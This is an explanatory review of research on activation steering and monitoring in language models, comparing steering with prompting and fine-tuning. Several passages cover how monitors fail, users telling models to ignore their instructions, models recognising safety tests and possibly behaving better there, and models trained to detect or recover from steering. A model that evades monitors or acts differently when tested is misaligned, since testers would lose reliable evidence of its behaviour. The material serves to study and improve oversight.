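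Fine-tuning can shift a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend. They can watch for this by giving the same prompts to successive versions of the model and projecting the activations onto a persona vector. If the average projection onto a flattery vector rises from 0.2 to 0.9 during training, the model may be becoming more flattering. The developers can then examine the latest training data, or subtract the vector when the model runs.

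Averaging the projection over hundreds of prompts can reveal a small shift even if the measurement is too noisy to judge any one response. This depends on the vector keeping its meaning as training changes the weights. If training alters how the model represents flattery, the projection could rise or fall without any change in behaviour, so developers also need to read some of the responses.

### Checks before relying on a monitor

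The same problem affects any probe after a model update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that activation monitors are tied to how one version of a model represents information, and that researchers usually test them only on that version. An operator should therefore keep a fixed set of labelled texts and rerun the monitor on them after each update, including small rounds of fine-tuning. Collecting labelled examples of what the monitor gets wrong takes much longer than extracting new vectors.

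Before using the probe for the first time, the operator should compare it with a rule based on length or a list of alarming words. A plain linear or logistic regression trained on the same activations is also a useful comparison, since the February 2025 results give little reason to expect an RFM to do much better.

The alarm threshold should be set using the traffic the monitor will run on. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of harmless sessions, and that threshold flagged 5.4% of them on their main test but 0.56% on ordinary coding. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per session. If errors are independent, a monitor that falsely flags one message in 1,000 will interrupt about 18% of sessions with 200 messages.

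A monitor's high test score doesn't establish what its alarms mean or that acting on them will help. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a detector scored 0.998 out of 1 at separating two groups of examples but may not have identified the malicious content. In another case, a monitor scored 0.94, but intervening when it raised an alarm could make agents less successful. Operators therefore need to test the whole response to an alarm, including the effect on users the monitor flags by mistake.

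A vector that steers well may still be a poor detector, and using one vector to steer and monitor at the same time distorts the reading. Concept vectors have length one, so steering with a coefficient of 0.6 raises the activation's projection onto the vector at that block by 0.6, regardless of the text. The monitor has to read each activation before the software adds the vector, and even then steering at earlier blocks affects the reading. An operator who wants to steer and monitor the same concept has to set the threshold from tests with steering switched on.

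## Comparing steering with prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to make a chatbot sound afraid of marriage is to tell it to. The prompts used to train the concept vector for this fear already include a suitable instruction, "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", which anyone can type without access to the model's activations. Steering is therefore worth using only if it does something that a written instruction can't, or does it better. When Davarmanesh and colleagues scored the 512 concepts, they compared one steering method with another, so their results don't show whether steering works better than prompting. AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, also includes prompting and fine-tuning, and much of the later debate is about its results.

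### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from public descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For each concept, GPT-4o mini answered 72 randomly chosen instructions, working the concept into every answer. The Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers to other instructions. The training data cost less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent per concept.

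To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single zero rating makes the score zero, so a model that praises the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. This procedure is stricter than the 512-concept benchmark, which keeps the best coefficient for each question.

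The researchers used a serious prompting baseline. They had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which reuses the template for these instructions, shows that each one has to make the model mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the procedure with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got 1.079 on the larger Gemma, almost exactly the original result.

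The table gives the steering scores, out of 2, and the average detection score. The detection score is the same ranking measure as in *PoolBench*, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection average | Steering average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
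| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Vector trained on sample answers | 0.912 | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

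LoReFT, a version of the ReFT method, matched prompting on the smaller model, but prompting far outperformed every other method on the larger one. ReFT-r1, which the researchers introduced with the benchmark, was the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning. It trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

The detection results are almost the reverse. Difference in means had the highest average, but it, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. The detection test may be fairly easy, though, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using any activations.

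A vector that detects a concept well can also be nearly useless for steering. The linear probe scored 0.940 on detection but 0.098 on steering. When the researchers used the labelled data to pick the best-detecting autoencoder feature for each concept, average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

AxBench didn't include an RFM. The most similar method it tested was difference in means, whose low score may be partly due to the training data. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, so the difference between the two averages also reflects how the two models write. The "fear of marriage" prompts avoid this particular problem because they use the same statements with and without the added sentence.

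### RePS and the effect of better training

Four months later, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Ordinary training shows the steered model a sample answer and makes that answer more likely. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction $x$, one with the concept ($y^c$) and one without it ($y$), and trains the steered model to prefer the first. It increases

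$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|} \log p(y^c \mid x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the steered model's probability and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The factor $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the concept answer unlikely. This matters for a request such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer, which a model would almost never do on its own.

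The other half of the training teaches suppression. The software removes the activation's component along the concept vector, and the model then has to prefer the ordinary answer. For example, if the concept vector is (0.97, 0.23), the activation (2, −1) has a component of 1.71 along it, and removing that component leaves about (0.34, −1.39). An activation that already points the other way stays unchanged.

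Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested two newer Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
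| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS beat prompting in some cases on the smallest model, but prompting has a clear lead in every column for models with 9 billion parameters or more. The last two columns come from a different set of 100 concepts with longer answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the first four.

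In AxBench, a vector trained on sample answers averaged 0.026, the worst result in the table. In the RePS comparison, ordinary training of a vector of nearly the same form, with the same basic objective, averaged 0.65 on the same four sets. The researchers varied the steering coefficient at random during training and searched 72 combinations of settings for each method on the small models (168 on the large ones). Most of the improvement therefore came from careful training, and a low AxBench score may reflect the tuning more than the method.

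Steering had a clearer advantage when users tried to override the operator's instructions. When they didn't, a written instruction still suppressed concepts better, scoring 1.258 on the 27-billion-parameter model against 1.031 for the RePS vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues then tested 20 simple rules with user messages that told the model to ignore its instructions. The steering vector scored 0.734, while the written instruction scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, presumably because they also follow the user's instructions better.

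A second attack fills the prompt with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. Against this attack, steering did much better than an instruction placed first and about as well as one placed last, though the model is prone to revealing an instruction placed last. All these attackers could only type text, whereas someone with the model's weights could switch the steering off.

### Steering with features found without labels

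A sparse autoencoder provides a ready-made set of directions, and a user may be able to search their descriptions instead of writing examples. But it is hard to know whether a description is right. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

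The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers increased it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they reduced it, the model no longer mentioned coffee in a sentence about a Brazilian crop in the Swedish breakfast. Steering with features for sadness and hypothetical statements also changed the output as their descriptions suggested.

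Other features were less reliable. One described as "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. Two other features had the same description, but all three behaved differently. A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Steering strength was also a problem. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. A pigeon feature made the model name the American robin at every strength tested.

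Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such failures are. But because a plausible description can be wrong, a user has to test the feature's effect on the output. A supervised vector's label can also be wrong, but the user can inspect the training examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders because their features were poorly described. They matched features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature for baseball, for example, should be active only in posts tagged "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA result and equalled it for some subjects, but prompting remained better.

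This is a real improvement, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each subject area. Their result shows that some features steer well when properly labelled, but not that a user who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it. Their method also needs labelled text, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they work without labels. They describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

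### What automatic feature steering costs

AxBench measures fluency and relevance but not whether answers are correct. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) examined correctness in *Mind the Performance Gap* using Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. When a user types a request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds autoencoder features that distinguish them and sets the strength of each feature.

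The researchers combined 14 such requests with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. They asked two Llama models to reason before answering, and GPT-4o mini rated the behaviour and coherence of the reasoning on scales up to 5:

| | Behaviour (8B) | Coherence (8B) | Correct (8B) | Behaviour (70B) | Coherence (70B) | Correct (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
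| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, but the small model lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy and half its coherence. It did worst when steered to be "educational and accessible", answering only 24.7% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options.

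Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best balance. It did no harm, but it also had little effect, raising the behaviour score on the large model by only 0.02. These prompts were therefore a weak test of what prompting can do. A longer instruction, like those in AxBench, might have changed the behaviour more and perhaps reduced accuracy.

Auto Steer was also at a disadvantage because the researchers tested only its default strength. A lower strength might have preserved most of the accuracy. The results are a good reason not to trust the default, but they don't show how much a carefully tuned RFM vector would reduce accuracy.

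### Can steering improve on prompting?

The *Science* study's claim that steering can improve a model's abilities beyond standard prompting seems to contradict AxBench. The claim concerns what UC San Diego calls "narrow, precise tasks", such as translating Python into C++. The team's explanation is that models "know more than they express in responses". If so, steering might bring out an ability that prompting did not.

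The AxBench and code-translation tasks are very different. In AxBench, a model must answer a question while bringing up an unrelated subject. These goals compete, and the instruction-following score fell with every method as the researchers increased the steering strength. In code translation, steering towards C++ should help with a request for C++, at least until it damages the text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* criticises AxBench for using very fine-grained concepts and for taking its instructions from a general collection instead of designing them to test each concept.

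The procedures differ too. AxBench used difference in means to steer one layer of a Gemma model. The *Science* study used RFM vectors at nearly every block, mostly in larger models from other families. The finding that larger models are more steerable probably doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because prompting also improves with size.

The number of attempts each method gets could matter more. As with the scores on the 512 concepts, a test that keeps the best of six coefficients can show an improvement even if the vector does nothing. This would give steering an unfair advantage over a single prompted answer. A fair test would fix the coefficient in advance or also give the prompt six attempts, preferably with different wordings.

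Prompting has since lost its lead on AxBench in some cases. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. The intervention scored higher than prompting, LoRA and earlier steering methods on the layer-20 concepts for both Gemma 2 models. It gained because its answers included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant. The method still requires someone to write the prompt it imitates.

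*Steer Like the LLM* also found that models followed instructions more accurately with prompting and steering together than with prompting alone, although some became less coherent. Sprejer and colleagues found that the combination helped on the small Llama but not on the large one, where Auto Steer alone changed the behaviour more.

A good prompt is usually the better way to make a model talk about a subject or adopt a style, while steering may improve results on a narrow task where the prompt alone falls short. The evidence doesn't show that steering is better than prompting in general. For most of the 512 concepts, a sentence asking the model to play the role would presumably work very well, since the same sentence creates the contrast in the training data.

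### Choosing a method

The methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | Access | Material | Computing and time | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only | A description of the behaviour | Minutes to write; extra tokens in every request | Users override or extract the instruction |
| Fine-tuning, such as LoRA | Weights, or a developer's training service | Sample answers, from ten to several hundred | Training passes through the whole model, plus a search for settings | Lasting damage to other abilities |
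| RFM or difference in means | Activations | Usually 50 to 400 labelled prompts | Under a minute to extract the vector; often an hour or more to find a coefficient | Incoherent text and side effects on other requests |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and a trained autoencoder | A feature description, preferably checked against labelled text | Quick with a known feature; up to a day to label and test features for one subject | Wrong descriptions, missing concepts and loss of accuracy |

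CLAS cuts the search for a coefficient to a few minutes. On the larger models, it also did better than fine-tuning when only ten sample answers were available. Fine-tuning is a serious alternative when there are a hundred or more, and an operator can merge LoRA's changes into the weights so the model runs without extra software.

Customers of a closed model can only prompt it or use whatever training service the developer sells. With an open model, prompting is still the sensible place to start, because a new prompt takes only a minute to write. People try many coefficients when steering, so it makes sense to try several prompt wordings before moving on to another method.

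Steering becomes more attractive when the operator wants a behaviour to hold against the user's wishes. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used difference in means to steer three code models towards particular programming languages and libraries. The vectors often still had an effect when the models were prompted to do the opposite. This may suit a company that wants all its code in one language, but a programmer who doesn't know about the vector may not understand why the model keeps using that language after being asked for another.

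Steering also suits cases where a behaviour needs fine adjustment, since changing a number is easier than finding words for "slightly more cautious". An autoencoder is most useful when nobody knows yet which concept to look for. With any of these methods, the operator should measure accuracy on ordinary tasks before and after the change, because a model can sound as intended and still get more answers wrong than before.

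## Models that recover from steering

A steered model sometimes recovers partway through an answer, while the software is still adding the steering vector. It starts writing about the subject the vector pushes it towards, then breaks off, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the original question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance, where "endogenous" means that it comes from within the model.

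In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 how to calculate probability while steering it towards lists of human body positions. The model's answer first recommended standing with feet together and counting each "zap" felt in the body. It then included the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake!", a statement that these methods were not real and the start of an explanation of how to count possible outcomes. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt lost points partly for an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some effect.

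### How often models recover

The researchers tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. As the model answered, they added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to each new token's activation at a single layer. They excluded features already active in the model's normal answer to the question. Where the features had labels, the researchers also excluded the more abstract half, because models rarely identify steering with abstract features as abnormal.

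They set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Steering this strong spoils most answers without turning them all into gibberish. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counted a new attempt only when the model explicitly started again, for instance with "Let me try again", and scored each attempt separately. An answer counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

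Llama 3.3 started again in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts led to a recovery. Each of the other four models recovered in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 first by a wide margin.

The study first appeared in February 2026, and a July revision for the International Conference on Machine Learning added several checks. On 20 new questions, Llama 3.3 recovered in 5.0% of answers. The researchers also steered it with vectors made without an autoencoder, by running the titles of random Wikipedia articles through the model and subtracting the average activation. With these vectors, it recovered in only 10 of 278 answers (3.6%), but this suggests that the effect doesn't depend on how the vector was made.

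The role of model size is less clear. Llama 3.3 was the only model tested with more than 27 billion parameters, so its training or design could also explain the difference. The choice of layer may have contributed too. The researchers steered layer 19 of 32 in the small Llama. In Llama 3.3, they steered layer 33 of 80, partly because recovery was easier to see there. This left 13 later layers to process the altered activations in the small Llama and 47 in Llama 3.3.

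### What makes a model start again

In February, McKenzie and colleagues wrote that the model corrects itself after "detecting deviation from expected activation patterns". They found 26 autoencoder features whose activity changed when answers were paired with the wrong questions. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar random features didn't reduce it.

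In the July version, the researchers no longer call these features "off-topic detectors" and do not claim to have found a clearly defined detection circuit. Eight of the 26 features were more active when the text was on topic, which is odd for a detector of off-topic text, yet removing only those eight also seemed to reduce recoveries. That result comes from a small test on the new questions, with 12 recoveries in 239 answers before removal and 7 to 9 after removing different sets of features.

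They also tested whether the model would start its answer again without being steered. They gave Llama 3.3 the opening of a steered, off-topic answer as the beginning of its own answer and let it continue without steering. It started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When they steered the model throughout on the same questions, it started again in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

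A matched-prefix experiment then examined what happens after the restart. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, it might stay on topic simply because language models tend to continue the text in front of them. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model on-topic text of matching length to continue. These are the average scores across 447 episodes:

| What the steered model continued from | Score out of 100 |
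|---|---|
| No added text | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for a little under half of the improvement. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* concludes in its lay summary that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the restart, but that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain why the model then stays on topic. The remaining gap may partly reflect how the episodes were chosen. If all 447 were successful recoveries, as the paper's definition implies, the last row includes only restarts that went well, while the row above it also includes continuations that went badly.

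### Are larger models easier or harder to steer?

The *Science* study found larger models more steerable, whereas here the largest model was the most likely to recover. The two results come from very different tests:

| | 512-concept benchmark | Recovery experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fear, expert, mood, persona or favourite place | A concrete topic unrelated to the question |
| Question | Leaves room for the concept | Asks for an explanation that the topic disrupts |
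| Vector | RFM, at nearly every block | Autoencoder feature, at one layer |
| Strength | Best of several for each question | Set to spoil most first attempts |
| Success | The answer fits the concept | The model starts again and improves |

McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until first attempts were about equally bad in every model. Their results therefore can't show whether large models are harder to steer, only what they do afterwards. The same model could be both the easiest to steer and the most likely to recover. Even Llama 3.3 recovered in only 4% of its steered answers.

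The choice of target probably matters a great deal. A model steered towards a fear of bacteria can name bacteria as the scariest thing in the world and still answer the question, whereas a model that lists body positions when asked to explain probability is off topic and can detect the mismatch in its own text. Moods and personas are closer to the abstract features that McKenzie and colleagues left out. The benchmark's short answers also leave little room to go off topic and start again.

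The kind of vector seems less important, given the result with Wikipedia titles, but the number of steered layers could matter. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the layers after the steered one help correct the answer. The *Science* procedure also steers each of those later layers, and nobody knows how often a model steered this way would recover.

Two other studies compare steering across model sizes. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used difference in means to make Llama 2 models refuse harmful requests more or less often. They summarised the peak effect $y$ for a model with $x$ billion parameters as

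$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

The formula gives 0.21 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for the one with 13 billion and 0.08 for the one with 70 billion. Nearly all the decline occurs between the two smaller models, and three points are too few to establish a curve with three adjustable numbers. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models may "drown out" the vector.

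They varied the layer but apparently not the steering strength, which could explain the decline. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama needed higher strengths to reach the same peak effect as the 8-billion-parameter version, and steering damaged its text less. At a fixed strength, the larger model could look harder to steer even though its best result is just as good.

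The findings on size therefore don't necessarily conflict. Large models may need stronger steering, tolerate it better and sometimes recover when the steered output clearly doesn't answer the question. A direct test would steer several sizes of one model family towards the same concepts, using long answers and both kinds of question.

### The forecast that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that simple steering vectors will fail on more capable models. Steering must be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but not so strong that the output becomes incoherent. If models learn to recover from stronger steering and the strength they can tolerate doesn't grow as fast, eventually no strength will work. The results in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* are consistent with a limited range of working strengths, since success rose and then fell as strength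 increased on all three models. But all three models are small, so the results can't show whether this range narrows as models grow.

The prediction matters most for safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* shows that adding a vector can suppress this recognition and make a model act as if real users were relying on it. If a model recovered from such steering without the tester noticing, the tester could mistake its behaviour in the test for its behaviour in ordinary use.

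The evidence for the forecast is thin. It comes from an attempt to make Gemma 3 models give a false answer to a factual question, which worked only on the smaller ones. The post's author asked them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered them with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". Two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, also gave a narrower window for the larger ones among them. The larger models broke down instead of returning to the right answer, so this differs from the recovery that McKenzie and colleagues describe. The author suspects that larger models store facts across more layers, which makes a fact harder to override, but acknowledges that false facts may be an unusually difficult target.

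In a comment on the post, another researcher reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters when steering through the models' weights instead. The post's author says that more elaborate methods seem to work on the most advanced Claude models.

The word "soon" is based on how quickly models learned to recognise tests. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote that one test looked unrealistic. By February 2026, the evaluation group Apollo Research couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had shown little deception partly because it recognised the tests. That progress was fast, but recognising tests is a different ability from recovering from steering. The best evidence of recovery comes from Llama 3.3, a model released in December 2024, and these studies don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 recover.

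A model that detects steering may still be unable to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector had been added and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. Before training, none of the models detected more than about 8%.

When the researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. At high steering strengths, the originals often produced nonsense, while the trained versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

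Detection could still undermine a safety test, since a model might behave well whenever it detects steering. Detection also depends on how the vectors are extracted. One model trained to detect difference-in-means vectors also detected 91% of vectors from logistic regression, but only 1% of those from PCA, which pointed in quite different directions from the training vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa didn't test RFM vectors, but a model trained this way would probably detect those close to the difference in means.

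### Resistance as protection

An open model that resisted steering would be harder to misuse if it stopped partway and refused even after an attacker had subtracted its refusal vector. McKenzie and colleagues found that instructing Llama 3.3 to stop and return to the subject if it went off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. When they fine-tuned the small Llama on examples of self-correction, it started again more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise.

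So far, this protection is weak. Even with the instruction, Llama 3.3 failed to recover in 85% of its answers. An attacker who can change a model's activations usually controls the prompt too, and can leave the instruction out. They can also increase the steering strength until the model can't recover. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards harmless topics, so it is unknown whether a model would recover when steered towards harmful content. According to AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, the UK AI Security Institute is funding further work on resistance to steering.

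Training a model to detect steering can also make it less safe. Without any steering, one of the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it.

### Signs of recovery in a model's answers

A tester can begin by searching steered answers for phrases such as "wait, that's not right", "I made a mistake" and "let me try again". Searching unsteered answers for the same phrases gives a baseline, which is essential for reasoning models because they often write such phrases normally. The answers need to be long enough for the model to recover. Scoring the text before and after each restart separately also helps, because a single score for the whole answer can make a recovery look like weak steering.

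An answer may also drift back to the question without an explicit correction, which is much harder to detect. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to find these silent recoveries, but it was too unreliable to use. A human reader gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Some of these answers had never gone off topic, some were entirely in another language and others stayed slightly off topic throughout. For now, a person has to read a sample of the answers in full to find silent recoveries.

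Testers should also try several strengths for each vector, because a test at one shared strength can miss many recoveries. Llama 3.3 started again in 7.4% of answers when McKenzie and colleagues set the strength separately for each feature, but in at most 2.7% when they used the same strength for every feature. Recoveries were most common slightly below the strength that brought the average score of first attempts down to 30 out of 100.

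If the steering is meant to hide from a model that it is being tested, the tester needs a visible sign of whether the steering is still working. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* used a model trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. If such a model left out type hints early in a long answer but added them later, that would suggest that the steering had worn off.

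## What successful steering shows about a model's inner concepts

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models contain many abstract concepts but that "they're not all actively exposed". The *Science* team concludes that models "know more than they express in responses". In the February 2025 preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues go further, suggesting that models may "know more than they know", with some information available only through an external predictor. They cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 said it didn't have the exact number of BBC staff but gave the information when researchers asked indirectly.

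How much steering adds to this case depends on how a concept vector relates to the model's own processing.

### Prediction, steering and use

Suppose a researcher has extracted a vector for fear of marriage. Three separate claims about it could be true:

1. An activation's position along the vector predicts whether the fear is present.
2. Adding the vector makes the model write as if it feared marriage.
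3. The model itself relies on this direction when it writes about the fear without steering.

Held-out prompts can test whether a vector predicts a concept, and steered answers can test whether the vector steers the model. Neither test shows that the model uses the vector when it isn't being steered, because steering could produce the same behavior through a different mechanism. To test use, a researcher could ask an unsteered model to play someone afraid of marriage, remove only the activations' component along the vector, and see whether the fear disappears while the rest of the answer stays intact.

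Subtracting a fixed multiple of the vector, as in the *Science* study, is close to this test but not the same. A coefficient of −0.6 moves one activation from 1.7 to 1.1 along the vector but moves another from 0.2 to −0.4, a value that might never occur in normal use. The answer could then change because the activation is unusual.

A method can detect concepts well but hardly steer the model, as with the linear probe in AxBench. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that an individual unit inside a model can reliably detect a concept without playing a single causal role in the model's computation.

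### Telling English from Chinese and turning one into the other

Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that prediction and steering go together as often as they do. Anyone can tell English from Chinese by glancing at the characters, but that doesn't help with translation. They see no reason to expect that a direction learned by telling the languages apart would turn one into the other. They illustrate the problem with a drawing of two ellipses, which we can reconstruct with numbers. Suppose a model has these activations for three sentences:

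| Sentence | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| B | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| C | (4, 0) | (7, 1) |

Adding (3, 1) translates every sentence correctly. But the second number is 0 for English and 1 for Chinese, which is enough to distinguish the languages, so a linear regression returns the direction (0, 1). Adding that to sentence B in English gives (0, 1), which is closest to the Chinese version of sentence A, so the model would switch to Chinese but output the wrong sentence.

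The translation direction is also a poor detector. Projections onto the unnormalized vector (3, 1) are −12, 0 and 12 for the English sentences and −2, 10 and 22 for the Chinese ones. These ranges overlap, so no threshold separates the languages.

In this example, the difference in means would find the right vector, because if translation moves every activation by the same amount, it moves the average by that amount too. The preprint's results don't show the advantage over regression that this would lead us to expect. All the methods did about equally well on human languages, and the regressions did better at turning Python into JavaScript. The counterexample shows how regression could go wrong, but real activations are evidently distributed differently.

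It is still unclear why adding the same vector works for every sentence. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering "a fundamental open question". One possible answer is that the vector only has to switch the output language. The model can already translate, and the prompt contains both the sentence and an instruction to write another version with the same meaning. Switching the language requires much less precision than moving each sentence to its exact translation.

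### Steering with random directions

An experiment by Hsu and colleagues fits this explanation. They used CLAS, which learns how strongly to steer each token, but replaced the concept vectors with random ones. They also tried changing only the first number in each activation. They call this number a neuron, though it is not one of the units in a block's small neural network that researchers usually mean by that word. These are the average accuracies over 11 tasks, in per cent, with the unsteered averages worked out from the results for each task:

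| Direction | Strength | Qwen (7B) | Llama (70B) | Llama (8B) | Llama (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Learned | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | Learned | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| First number only | Learned | 64.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| RFM | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| First number only | Fixed | 29.0 | 30.5 | 19.3 | 21.3 |
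| No steering | – | 31.8 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 20.4 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With learned strengths, steering raised accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

| Task | RFM | Random | First number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Chinese and French | 47.3 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Writing C++ | 62.3 | 62.3 | 49.8 |
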